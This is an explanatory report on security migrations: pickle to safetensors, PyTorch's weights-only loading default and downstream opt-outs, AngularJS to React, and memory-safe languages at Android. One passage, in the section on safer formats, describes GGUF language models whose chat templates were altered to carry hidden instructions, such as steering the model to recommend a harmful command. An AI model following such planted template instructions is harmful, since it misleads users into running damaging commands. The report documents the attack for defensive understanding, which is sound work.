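| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% replaced each year | 34.2% | 26.7% | 21.5% | 9.3% |
| 60% replaced each year | 23.5% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| 30% replaced, and no new repositories contain pickle | 31.4% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 30% replaced, and a fifth of surviving pickle repositories delete their pickle files each year | 27.9% | 18.4% | 13.1% | 6.3% |

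Faster turnover lowers pickle's share sooner but doesn't change where it ends up. Only changing what people publish or removing old files can do that. Over three years, deleting a fifth of the old files annually lowers the share slightly more than stopping all new pickle, because the old stock is so much larger at the start, but stopping new pickle lowers it more in the long run.

This calculation doesn't count conversions that leave the pickle file in place, but they reduce the share of repositories that offer only pickle, which may be the better measure of how many users have to use it. The calculation also combines figures from two studies with different methods, so it is better for comparing strategies than for forecasting a date.

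### Moving the format upstream

Lowering the 9.3% depends largely on the tools people use to save models. Hugging Face could change how its own transformers library saved them, but many developers save models directly with PyTorch, whose standard function still writes pickle.

In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation took over the trademark, the code and the power to set the project's rules, although Hugging Face's two main developers continued to run the project day to day. Existing files and programs kept working. Other companies now have less reason to worry about depending on a competitor's format, and their engineers have a documented way to become maintainers.

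The more important change, having PyTorch itself save models as safetensors, was still only a plan, which Hugging Face said it was working on with the PyTorch team. In the PyTorch Foundation's announcement (2026), two Hugging Face staff members described the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". If PyTorch made safetensors its default, developers who had never heard of pickle's dangers would stop producing pickle files. Researchers who save whole objects would still need another format, because safetensors can't hold those objects.

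### What the safer formats leave open

Safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but a model with an unusual design still needs Python code that describes how to use its weights, and publishers often put this code in the same repository. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing sites. When a user agrees to run such code, it has the same access to their computer as any other program they start, even if the weights file is safe.

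This is still an improvement on pickle because people can read the code before running it, and in the transformers library they have to opt in with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The setting may protect them less than it seems to, because many users will turn it on if a model won't load without it, and Siddiq and colleagues found that developers were persistently confused about what it allows.

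Attackers can also target a model's behaviour. GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, stores numbers and descriptive data rather than instructions for Python. It also holds a chat template, a small script that arranges the user's messages into the text the model reads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The attackers had altered the templates to add instructions that users couldn't see, such as telling the model to recommend a harmful command. Some files also had a malicious program hidden after the model data.

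Five models is a tiny share of more than three million, though the scan could have missed attacks that worked differently. One person can download a file many times, so there were probably fewer than 2,428 victims. Safetensors would have blocked the hidden programs, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, the weakness that the auditors had found in 2023. It wouldn't have stopped the altered templates, since safetensors models also use templates, usually kept in a separate file.

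## Changing a default that breaks working code: PyTorch model loading

When a publisher leaves a pickle file online, the people who download it have to protect themselves, and many of them open it with PyTorch's `torch.load`. PyTorch's developers could protect these users by restricting that function, without waiting for publishers to convert their files. But the restriction also stops some harmless models from loading. The developers took 27 months to make it the default, and the maintainers of several downstream libraries turned it off.

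### From an option to the default

| Version | Date | What `torch.load` does if the user specifies nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | October 2022 | Loads without restrictions |
| 2.4 | July 2024 | Loads without restrictions and shows a warning |
| 2.6 | January 2025 | Uses weights-only loading |

PyTorch (2022) introduced weights-only loading in version 1.13, released on 28 October 2022. The code change that added it, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, left it off by default. PyTorch (2024) added the warning in version 2.4, released on 24 July 2024.

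Sources differ on when the default changed. Kellas and colleagues give November 2024, about when the change reached PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions that few ordinary users install. Most users got the change in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025, so they had about six months of warnings.

PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)* added a warning that appeared only when the user hadn't set `weights_only`. In it, the developers explained that a malicious file could run code, announced that the default would change, and recommended `weights_only=True` for any file the user didn't fully control. But users who wrote `weights_only=False` also stopped seeing the warning, and the new default later had no effect on their code.

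To show why the change was necessary, mikaylagawarecki cited an attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. An intern there had disrupted large training runs, partly by planting malicious code in checkpoints, the snapshots developers save while training a model. Because the attacker was an insider, the usual advice to open only files from trusted sources might not have helped.

### What the restricted loader accepts

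The restricted loader's approved list originally covered basic data types, such as numbers, text and lists, along with PyTorch's tensors. Files of plain weights need little more, so people who load only those files shouldn't notice the new default.

Files with other contents can fail to load, and mikaylagawarecki warned of trouble with whole saved models, specialised kinds of tensor, and arrays from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work.

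A user whose file fails to load can approve the particular functions it needs or switch the protection off. PyTorch's guide to saving and loading, *Serialization semantics*, describes how to approve a function for the whole program or for one block of code. For old files that contain a whole model, though, it recommends switching the protection off.

### How many models it rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader would reject published models. They took the 1,500 most downloaded of 4,553 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and used a tool that lists the functions in a pickle file without running it. They were able to analyse 1,426 repositories, of which 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would reject. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025, up to a fifth of the total for popular pickle-only repositories.

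The test may overstate the problem for published models, because it counts a repository as failing even if only one of its models fails to load. But it leaves out private files, which could fail more often because researchers are more likely to save custom objects in them.

Together, the 219 repositories used only 36 functions that weren't on the list, many from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers. PyTorch's developers might have prevented much of the breakage by reviewing those 36, although some may have been too dangerous to approve.

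Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible tool called PickleBall. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions that library's models legitimately need, and blocks the rest. In a test on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall did. Still, rejecting about one harmless model in five would be a lot of breakage for a default.

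### How downstream developers responded

The best-documented case is flair, the text-analysis library whose maintainers turned off weights-only loading in their own code. One of its models, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. Hugging Face's scanner flags the file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the file's operations and flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, and few users would do that.

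Flair still had the opt-out a year after the default changed. According to HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026), the security firm emailed flair's maintainers about it in December 2025 and February 2026, then published its findings on 26 February with no reply on record. It rated the flaw's severity 8.4 out of 10. Flair also had a risk that PyTorch's default couldn't have removed. NVD's *CVE-2026-76843 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a function in two flair releases that calls pickle directly instead of through `torch.load`.

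Other developers opted out to keep their code working. In a proposed change to fairseq, a Meta library for language and speech models, vviitani-amd set `weights_only=False` for this reason. *Fix*, a change to a copy of the Coqui speech-generation library, added the same setting for compatibility with PyTorch 2.6.

People who package software can also opt out of the safer default on their users' behalf. Torchsnapshot, a tool for saving the state of a training run, hadn't adapted to the new default. The maintainers of Nixpkgs, a large collection of ready-to-install software, patched the unsafe setting into their version in *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*. Their users received the unsafe setting, though neither they nor torchsnapshot's developers had added it.

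The warning gave developers time to prepare, but it also led some of them to lock in the unsafe behaviour before the default changed. Ultralytics makes YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. In a copy of its code posted by sunsmarterjieleaf, the loading function sets `weights_only=False` whenever the caller hasn't chosen a setting, to avoid warnings, according to a comment in the code. The developers of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, also wrote explicit settings into their code after seeing the warning. *Add explicit parameters for torch.load (#6751)* leaves for later the task of changing the setting to `True` "where necessary" in files other than tests.

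In June 2026 Ultralytics added weights-only loading to YOLO, with an automatically generated list of approved functions, but left it off by default so that existing code would keep working. In August, Ultralytics' *New Release* cut the extra time needed for weights-only loading by about 40% but left ordinary loading unrestricted. Much like PyTorch users in 2022, YOLO users therefore had to know about the protection and turn it on.

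By contrast, the developers of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running trained models, made two of their tools request weights-only loading explicitly in April 2026. The change, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)*, was meant to protect against attackers who swap a file or persuade someone to download a malicious one. The following month, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* (adrianlizarraga, 2026) extended this to the rest of the code. An explicit request also protects people using PyTorch versions before 2.6, where loading is unrestricted by default.

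These developers probably gave up little, because the first two tools they changed load checkpoints that should contain only weights and other simple data. File contents may explain the different responses better than attitudes to security do. Even within one code base, developers made different choices for different files. In the copy of Coqui's library, one change adds the safe setting in several places, including where the program loads a file of audio statistics.

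Nobody appears to have published a count of opt-outs since the default changed. These cases fit the prediction that developers will turn off a default that breaks their code, but they can't show how many did. Siddiq and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that adoption of weights-only loading was still low because of compatibility concerns, but they gave no figure. Researchers could get a rough count with Bandit, a Python security checker whose *B614* rule looks for unsafe uses of `torch.load`. They would need to weight the results by number of users, because one opt-out in a library like YOLO probably affects more people than hundreds in abandoned projects.

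### Whether safe settings deserve their users' trust

A safe setting can backfire if it makes people less careful than its protection justifies. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in two features that their developers promoted as secure. Three were in the safe mode of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and three were in Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving models built with scikit-learn, which covers simpler kinds of machine learning. All six let a malicious model run code when someone loaded it.

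Keras and Skops both describe a model's structure in JSON, the text format that safetensors uses for its headers. Unlike safetensors, they used the JSON to decide which Python functions to call, so the format alone didn't make them safe.

The developers fixed all six flaws, but the researchers soon got around one of the fixes. Keras's developers had first limited models to functions from a few trusted libraries, mainly Keras itself, and the researchers bypassed this limit by using Keras's own functions. Another flaw was that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team, which handled the report, declined to fix this and said it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, a barrier that should hold against a determined attacker. The Keras team then fixed the flaw themselves.

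Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They showed those 53 people short pieces of loading code with the protection on or off, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each one and to say what worried them.

| | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Average comfort with Keras | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Worried that a Keras model could run code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
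| Average comfort with PyTorch | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried that a PyTorch model could run code | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Respondents were right to feel safer with Keras's `safe_mode` on, since it blocks the easiest attacks. But so few still worried about Keras that many were probably reading too much into the word "safe". The name may also have alerted respondents to the risk when the protection was off, because `safe_mode=False` looks more alarming than `weights_only=False`. Only about half the respondents worried about unrestricted loading in PyTorch, although it can run an attacker's code just as Keras can with the protection off.

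The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts. PyTorch's safe option requires users to get the model's code separately, which respondents may have counted as another risk. The survey is better evidence that labels affect confidence than of the size of the effect.

Of the 53 respondents, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files. But when the researchers uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, the site labelled two malicious Skops models "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

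Weights-only loading also had security flaws. GitHub's *GHSA 53q9 r3pm 6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public database, describes a critical flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the setting on. In GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), the person who reported the flaw noted that PyTorch's documentation had called the setting safe. The last affected version was 2.5.1, so anyone who delayed moving to 2.6 because of the breaking default also missed the fix. GitHub's *GHSA 63cw 57p8 fm3p* describes another serious flaw, in which a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory, which might also let it run code. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a description of the setting's limits to their security policy. The setting is still worth having, because unrestricted loading lets an attacker run code without exploiting a flaw.

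Hugging Face had similar trouble with `trust_remote_code`, the setting that makes users agree before a model's custom code runs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three serious flaws in Diffusers, an image-generation library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for consent in one place and loaded the code in another, so it could run code the check had not covered. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the loading step.

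A flaw in the transformers library was less severe. Some versions saved a model's code to the user's disk before asking for consent, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The code couldn't run without consent at that point, but it stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and another program sharing the folder might run it later. No fix was available when the centre published the notice on 1 September 2026.

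### Other defaults in AI infrastructure

PyTorch Hub downloads a model's code from GitHub and runs it. Before version 2.11, released in March 2026, it did this for any repository and only showed a warning if the repository wasn't on a trusted list. In that version, PyTorch's developers replaced the warning with a request for confirmation, which users can skip by writing `trust_repo=True`. Most existing code needs no edits, but an automated job has nobody present to answer the request, so its owner has a good reason to opt out. It is too early to tell how many will.

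Keras and Skops handled older formats differently. Keras's developers extended safe mode to the old format. Skops had a feature that silently switched to a pickle-based loader, and its maintainers changed it to do this only if the user sets `allow_pickle`. Neither change helps people who don't upgrade. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras released important security fixes in version 3.9.0, versions from 2023 were still getting far more downloads than most newer ones.

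In July 2026 PyTorch's developers enabled `torch.load` to open safetensors files without a separate library (PyTorch, 2026). The change makes the safer format easier to use and didn't force anyone to edit working code. It doesn't protect people who keep loading pickle files, so it complements the restricted loader rather than replacing it.

### Designing a breaking change

Six months is a short warning for a library like PyTorch, because downstream developers have to update their own code and then get their users to upgrade. More time wouldn't have helped much with developers who had already silenced the warning. PyTorch's developers could have kept showing the warning to people who wrote `weights_only=False`, but people who load only their own files would then have seen it constantly and perhaps learned to ignore it. Working directly with maintainers of the most popular downstream libraries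 might have achieved more, since they choose the setting for many other people.

The wording of the error also matters, because users read it when deciding what to do. PyTorch's message lists switching off the protection first, with a note that this "will likely succeed" and a warning to do it only with trusted files. The second option, approving functions, can take much longer because the user may have to approve them one at a time. For example, if a file needs five unapproved functions and it takes four minutes to read each error and approve the function, the user spends 20 minutes, compared with perhaps one minute to switch the protection off.

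PyTorch has a command that lists a file's unapproved functions in advance, but it can miss some that appear only during loading. If the error message included that list and a line of code to copy, the safer remedy would be nearly as quick as the unsafe one. Some users would approve the whole list without reading it, and an attacker could exploit that, so the message would also need to point out functions known to be dangerous.

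An opt-out can also affect more code than the person using it intends. One PyTorch environment variable, a setting that applies to a whole program, turns off the protection wherever the code doesn't specify a choice, including inside other people's libraries. Another, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the protection on everywhere, even where a developer has written `weights_only=False`. A company's security team could use it to override opt-outs like flair's, but models that depend on those opt-outs would stop loading, so the team would have to test them first.

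When a safer default visibly breaks a library, users complain to that library's maintainers, and Kellas and colleagues describe this pressure as one reason maintainers turn the protection off. Hidden failures cause fewer complaints but can be more dangerous. When Keras ignored safe mode for older files, models loaded normally and users had no sign that they were unprotected. If a loader can't apply the protection a user has asked for, it should stop with an error, even though some users will respond by opting out.

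## Replacing code that cannot be converted: AngularJS to React

A developer whose model won't load in PyTorch can usually fix the problem in minutes, but a team that wanted to leave AngularJS had to rewrite its application. Teams that moved to React gained some protection against cross-site scripting, though few seem to have moved for that reason. The case therefore helps test whether a safety improvement can spread as part of a product people want for other reasons.

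### How an attacker's text becomes code

Cross-site scripting, in which one person's text runs as code in another person's browser, can also happen on sites built without AngularJS. If a shop puts customer reviews into its pages unchanged, an attacker can post a review containing a script, and each visitor's browser will run it as part of the shop's code. The script can then read what the visitor sees on the site and act as the visitor.

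The usual defence is *escaping*, which replaces characters that have special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with codes that display them as ordinary text. The browser then shows the attacker's script as text instead of running it.

AngularJS escaped text by default in most places. Its check on raw HTML has been on by default since version 1.2, according to the documentation for `$sce`, the checking service. To skip the check, a developer has to call a function such as `$sce.trustAsHtml`, which a reviewer can easily search for.

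The weak point was the templates, because AngularJS searches the page for expressions in double curly braces and runs them. PortSwigger's *XSS without HTML* compares two almost identical pages on which the server escapes a visitor's text before inserting it. The page without AngularJS is safe, but an attacker can exploit the one that loads it by submitting an expression. Ordinary escaping doesn't change curly braces because they have no special meaning in HTML.

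Early versions ran these expressions in a sandbox, which limited what they could reach. Researchers kept finding ways out, which the Angular team patched between versions 1.2.0 and 1.5.0. Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* explains that the sandbox was meant to keep different parts of an application separate and was never a security feature. Developers kept relying on it for security, so the team removed it in version 1.6, released on 8 December 2016 (AngularJS, *1.6.0 rainbow-tsunami*, 2016). As with Keras's safe mode, a partial protection had given people too much confidence. But the sandbox had made attacks somewhat harder, so a site that upgraded without fixing its templates became slightly less secure.

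React avoids this problem because developers write the page's structure in JavaScript and normally compile it before the site goes live. React doesn't search the finished page for expressions, and it escapes the values that developers embed. To insert raw HTML, a developer has to use the property `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` and wrap the HTML in an object with the key `__html`. This is deliberately awkward, to discourage casual use and make risky lines easy to find. React doesn't check HTML inserted this way, though, so AngularJS was stricter on that point.

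### From the 2014 announcement to the end of support

In October 2014, the Angular team presented a second version that was incompatible with the first and required new template syntax and a new architecture. Igor Minar, one of the lead developers, said the team wanted the best possible tools, "not constrained by maintaining backwards compatibility", according to Telerik, a maker of developer tools. Minar also said that work on a migration path would begin once there was an initial version, so AngularJS users had to plan without knowing what the path would look like.

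Google had its own reasons to provide one, since more than 2,000 of its internal applications used Angular by 2015, according to the consultancy Atmosera. In March 2015 the team said it would keep focusing on the old version as long as most visitors still went to that version's website, InfoQ reported. This reassured users but gave them no deadline for leaving.

Strumpflohner (2016) noted in *Angular version 2.0.0 released!!* that the new version arrived with a migration path, about two years after the announcement. AngularJS entered long-term support on 1 July 2018. The Angular team planned to end it in mid-2021 but added six months because the pandemic had hurt many companies, and support ended on 31 December 2021.

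React became far more popular in the meantime, but probably more because new projects chose it than because existing projects switched to it. Among the 15,000 most popular projects on GitHub, Ferreira found 988 that had used React at some point and 263 that had used AngularJS or its successor. Of the 46 developers who answered a question about switching, only four had already left Angular. Two of them had moved to the Vue framework and one had ended up with React. Two more developers planned to move from Angular to React.

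Most of the others (35) had no plans to switch, most often because their system worked well. Seven of the 35 said they would nevertheless choose a different framework for a new project. The survey covered popular public projects, so it may not represent companies' private applications.

### Who still uses AngularJS

Similarweb's *Angular JS Market Share & Usage Stats* (2026) counted 2,402,500 websites using AngularJS on 11 March 2026, more than four years after support ended. Aguko's *Global JavaScript Frameworks Usage Statistics and Market Share* (2026) gave AngularJS 6% and React 34% in April. Those are shares of a market of 70 technologies, including an animation library, not of all websites. WMTips, which analysed about four million websites, found AngularJS on 36 US government sites.

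Services like these identify a framework from a site's publicly visible traces, so they can easily miss applications behind a company login, where much of the remaining AngularJS code may be. Finding AngularJS on a site also does not prove that an attacker could exploit it. However, the risk to owners grows over time because Google no longer fixes newly discovered flaws in the framework.

### Why teams had to rewrite their code

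The safetensors converter only had to copy numbers from one file format to another. An AngularJS application contains its developers' decisions about how the page should behave, in a form that React can't use. In AngularJS, the data and the page can update each other. React passes data in one direction, from the program to the page, and divides the page into components that can each hold their own data. A converter would have had to decide which component should hold each piece of data, and the old code often doesn't specify this. Tools could translate some of the visible layout, but developers still had to correct the result.

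*On the (un‐)adoption of JavaScript front‐end frameworks* (Ferreira, Borges and Valente, 2021) found that in every project studied, migrating to a new framework took at least as long as the project had spent using the old one. These durations probably overstate the labour involved, because a project can spread a migration over years while doing other work.

A team could either rewrite the whole application before releasing it or run both frameworks in one application. *Angular 1 and Angular 2 integration* (Strumpflohner, 2015) describes the same choice for teams that stayed with Angular. Franklin's *Migrating complex JavaScript applications* is a first-hand account of the gradual approach at a company selling concert tickets. The company couldn't stop fixing bugs for a year, which ruled out a complete rewrite.

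Franklin's team used ngReact, a plugin that displays React components inside an AngularJS application. The developers reviewed every feature and deleted the ones nobody needed. They replaced the smallest components first and then the larger ones containing them, and released React code to customers on the second day. Because the same page now mixed two frameworks, they relied on five browser tests that followed a customer's main steps and worked with either framework. The migration still caused some bugs. Colleagues outside engineering were frustrated to hear that the product would stay mostly the same for a year, until the developers explained how the work would help them and fixed some long-standing bugs.

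Running both frameworks spreads out the work of migrating but delays the safety gain. While a page still loads AngularJS, an attacker may be able to exploit its templates, even if React displays most of the page. A site that stops migrating halfway has much the same problem as a publisher who adds a safetensors file but keeps the pickle.

### Why teams moved

Franklin's team didn't dislike AngularJS, and Franklin says they wouldn't have migrated just because the product used it. They picked React because they all knew it well and could introduce it one component at a time. They promised their colleagues easier bug fixes, faster loading on phones and quicker responses to requests. Safety had more influence at ButterCMS, a content-management software company, which considered its options as AngularJS's security patches and support were coming to an end. That gave the company a reason to leave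 AngularJS, but it listed speed among its main reasons for choosing React.

Surveys also suggest that safety mattered little. Ferreira's respondents mentioned reasons for choosing their frameworks 93 times and never cited security. Of their 16 mentions of Angular's drawbacks, one concerned security. *Factors and actors leading to the adoption of a JavaScript framework* (2016) drew on interviews with 18 developers, and Ferreira's summary of its findings lists performance, ease of use, other people's influence, practical fit and price. *AngularJS in the Wild* (2016) surveyed 460 developers, and the frequent problems it reported included the complicated way of declaring directives, which are AngularJS's custom page elements.

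Developers may care about security without mentioning it, especially if they assume that any major framework will escape text for them. Whatever their reasons for choosing React, people who started new projects with it got its safer handling of templates by default. A popular product can spread a safety gain this way, but it can also spread a weakness, as happened when researchers adopted pickle along with PyTorch. Sites still running AngularJS don't benefit from React's safer default. Nobody appears to have measured how much cross-site scripting fell among sites that switched.

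### What Google achieved inside one company

Google had much more success making its own applications safer. Kern (2024) reports in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that around 2014, each large, complex web application, such as Gmail, tended to have tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year. A decade later, the total across all applications built on Google's safer internal frameworks was in the low single digits. Google Photos' web interface had never had a reported cross-site scripting flaw.

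If just ten applications had each had 20 flaws a year, a fall from 200 flaws to four would be a 98% reduction. Kern describes an approach that covers hundreds of applications and thousands of developers.

Google had found that training developers and scanning finished code weren't enough. A large application can have hundreds of places where text might become code, and one mistake can let an attacker in. Google's security engineers therefore changed the functions that put HTML on a page to accept only a type of value called `SafeHtml` instead of ordinary text. Developers can create `SafeHtml` only with approved tools that escape or clean the content. If a developer passes in a visitor's review directly, automatic checks reject the code, usually before it can run. The engineers used the same method for database queries, and Kern makes a similar case for memory-safe languages.

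Google could do this because it controlled the frameworks, the build tools and the code that used them. It also bore much of the cost of an attack, so it had reason to pay for prevention. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers, which keeps the cost per application low. Even Google exempted some older components that nobody had yet rewritten, which account for part of the remaining risk.

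Kern's figures come from inside Google and have no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall. Still, the fall was very large, and cross-site scripting remained near the top of industry lists of common flaws over the same period. Google has also proposed a web standard called Trusted Types, which lets browsers enforce a similar rule on any site. Outside Google, each site's owner has to decide to turn it on and fix whatever it breaks.

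### A critical flaw in the replacement

React later turned out to have a far more serious flaw. Newer versions can run part of an application on the server, and the Server Functions feature lets a visitor's browser call functions there. According to React (2025), a mistake in decoding the browser's requests let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) classed it as unsafe deserialisation, where rebuilding received data can run an attacker's code, as with pickle.

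The flaw was in React's new server features and didn't affect applications that used React only in the browser, so it doesn't cast doubt on React's escaping. But a team that moved from AngularJS and later adopted those features would have swapped a risk to its visitors' browsers for a risk to its own servers. It would also have had a maintained product, whereas AngularJS users could no longer expect Google to fix flaws. A researcher reported the React flaw on 29 November 2025, and the React team published a fix on 3 December, after arranging temporary protections with hosting companies.

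Attackers moved quickly too. Jones's *React2Shell Reflections* (2026) reports that a working public exploit appeared within 30 hours of the fix. By 12 December, attackers had broken into more than 50 organisations and over half of the systems at risk were still unpatched, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025). Briefly's *Half of exposed React servers remain unpatched amid attacks* reports that the security firm Wiz also put the unpatched share at about half.

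On those estimates, nearly half of users had installed the fix within nine days, far faster than any of the four migrations. Most needed only a small update within the version they already used, and they had an obvious reason to hurry. Particle's *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates as React Ships New RSC Fixes* reports that some then had to update again, because the React team found further flaws in the interim versions. The slowest users were still exposed months later. In April 2026 researchers at Cisco described an automated campaign that had used the original flaw to break into at least 766 machines, according to AlgeriaTech (2026).

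## Starting with new code: memory-safe languages

A team leaving AngularJS had to rewrite its application to remove the old risk. Companies with millions of lines of C and C++ face a much bigger rewrite, and most haven't attempted one. Google's Android team avoided a full rewrite by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone. The number of memory-safety flaws reported in Android still fell by more than four-fifths in five years.

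### How a program reads past the end of a list

Suppose a program stores a three-byte message in a list called `packet`. Programmers count positions from zero, so the bytes are at 0, 1 and 2. If a C program reads `packet[3]`, it usually gets whatever comes next in memory, which could be part of somebody's password. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, worked much like this. The library used the length stated in an incoming message without checking it, so an attacker could state a false length and receive contents of the server's memory.

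Writing past the end can be worse. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets aside eight bytes for a password and keeps a marker nearby that records whether the password was correct. Someone who types a long enough password overwrites the marker and gets in.

Java and Go check every position in an array before using it and stop with an error if it is out of range. They also have a *garbage collector*, a part of the running program that frees memory only when nothing can reach it, so code can't use memory that has already been freed. The collector uses some time and memory.

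Rust also checks positions while the program runs. In an example from *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026), `packet.get(3)` returns `None`, and the programmer has to decide what a missing byte means. Rust manages memory without a garbage collector. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects any code that could still refer to the data after that point.

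Some low-level work breaks these rules, so Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. A mistake in such a block can undermine the safe code that relies on it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a Microsoft lab had found several memory flaws in Rust's standard library, including some that a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger.

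### Where the 70% figure comes from

People often say that memory errors cause about 70% of serious security flaws. The figure comes mainly from Microsoft and from Google's Chrome team, which each counted the flaws in their own products around 2019 and 2020 and got similar results.

The 70% figure comes from large products written mostly in C and C++, and it counts only the flaws that someone found and reported. A web application written in Python would have a very different mix of flaws. The figure also doesn't show what share of successful attacks use memory errors, since many attackers steal a password instead. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) applies the 70% to software vulnerabilities in general, which goes further than the original counts support.

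### What happened at Android

Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. It already used Java and Kotlin for much of the system, and it brought in Rust for low-level code that would otherwise have been written in C or C++. By 2025, Google's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, measured as lines added minus lines deleted.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
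|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The share of flaws that involve memory safety can fall just because other kinds become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 it had recorded by September, which would be a drop of about 84%. The count rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer over the same period, so the new languages probably didn't cause the whole drop.

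*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even if five or six were more typical, Rust's rate would still be around 900 times lower. However, researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

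Rust also seems to have made developers faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote both languages, so the differences can't be explained simply by better programmers choosing Rust, though teams may still have used it for easier jobs. If the figures are even roughly right, Rust gives developers a benefit besides safety that they will notice every week.

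### Why the gains come before the old code goes

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but the number of flaws could fall because flaws are concentrated in new code. People find and fix some of the flaws as they test and use released code, so code becomes safer with age as long as nobody changes it much. Google estimated that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure comes from a 2022 study of open-source software and the higher one from Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

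If flaws have a half-life of *h* years, the number left from an original *F* after *t* years is

*F* × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Suppose developers have added the same amount of C++ to a product every year for 20 years. Each year's code starts with 100 memory flaws, and their half-life is two years. The latest year's code has 100 flaws, the previous year's has 71, the one before that has 50, and so on, for a total of about 341. The table shows what happens next, assuming that safe code adds no memory flaws.

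| | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new code stays in C++ | 341 | 341 | 341 | 341 |
| Half of new code is in a safe language | 341 | 256 | 213 | 192 |
| All new code is in a safe language | 341 | 171 | 85 | 43 |

Code at least four years old makes up 80% of this product but contains only about 85 of the 341 flaws. If a team stopped adding C++, it would remove half of the flaws in two years without rewriting anything, whereas rewriting all the old code would remove only a quarter. A malicious pickle file, by contrast, is as dangerous after five years as on the day someone uploaded it, so the turnover formula for model files counts every old file equally.

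Teams can't switch languages overnight. Google simulated a product that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. The simulation assumed that the average flaw survives 2.5 years (a half-life of about 1.7 years). Memory flaws still fell sharply by the end of the simulation, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

These half-lives depend on the tools people used to look for flaws, and AI has changed those tools. Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each, according to the Russian report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, which the report attributes partly to AI analysis of the code. The Linux developers catalogue flaws very liberally, and many of these may be minor. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that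 an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in six months in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which Google had tested heavily for years. A conventional testing tool found 37 in the same six months, with only about a quarter of them in common.

So old code probably holds more flaws than earlier estimates implied. That makes leaving it alone riskier, since attackers can use the same AI tools, but the case for writing new code in a safe language is no weaker. Flaws should disappear faster if maintainers can keep up with the reports, but Linux's maintainers have described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*.

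### What the switch costs

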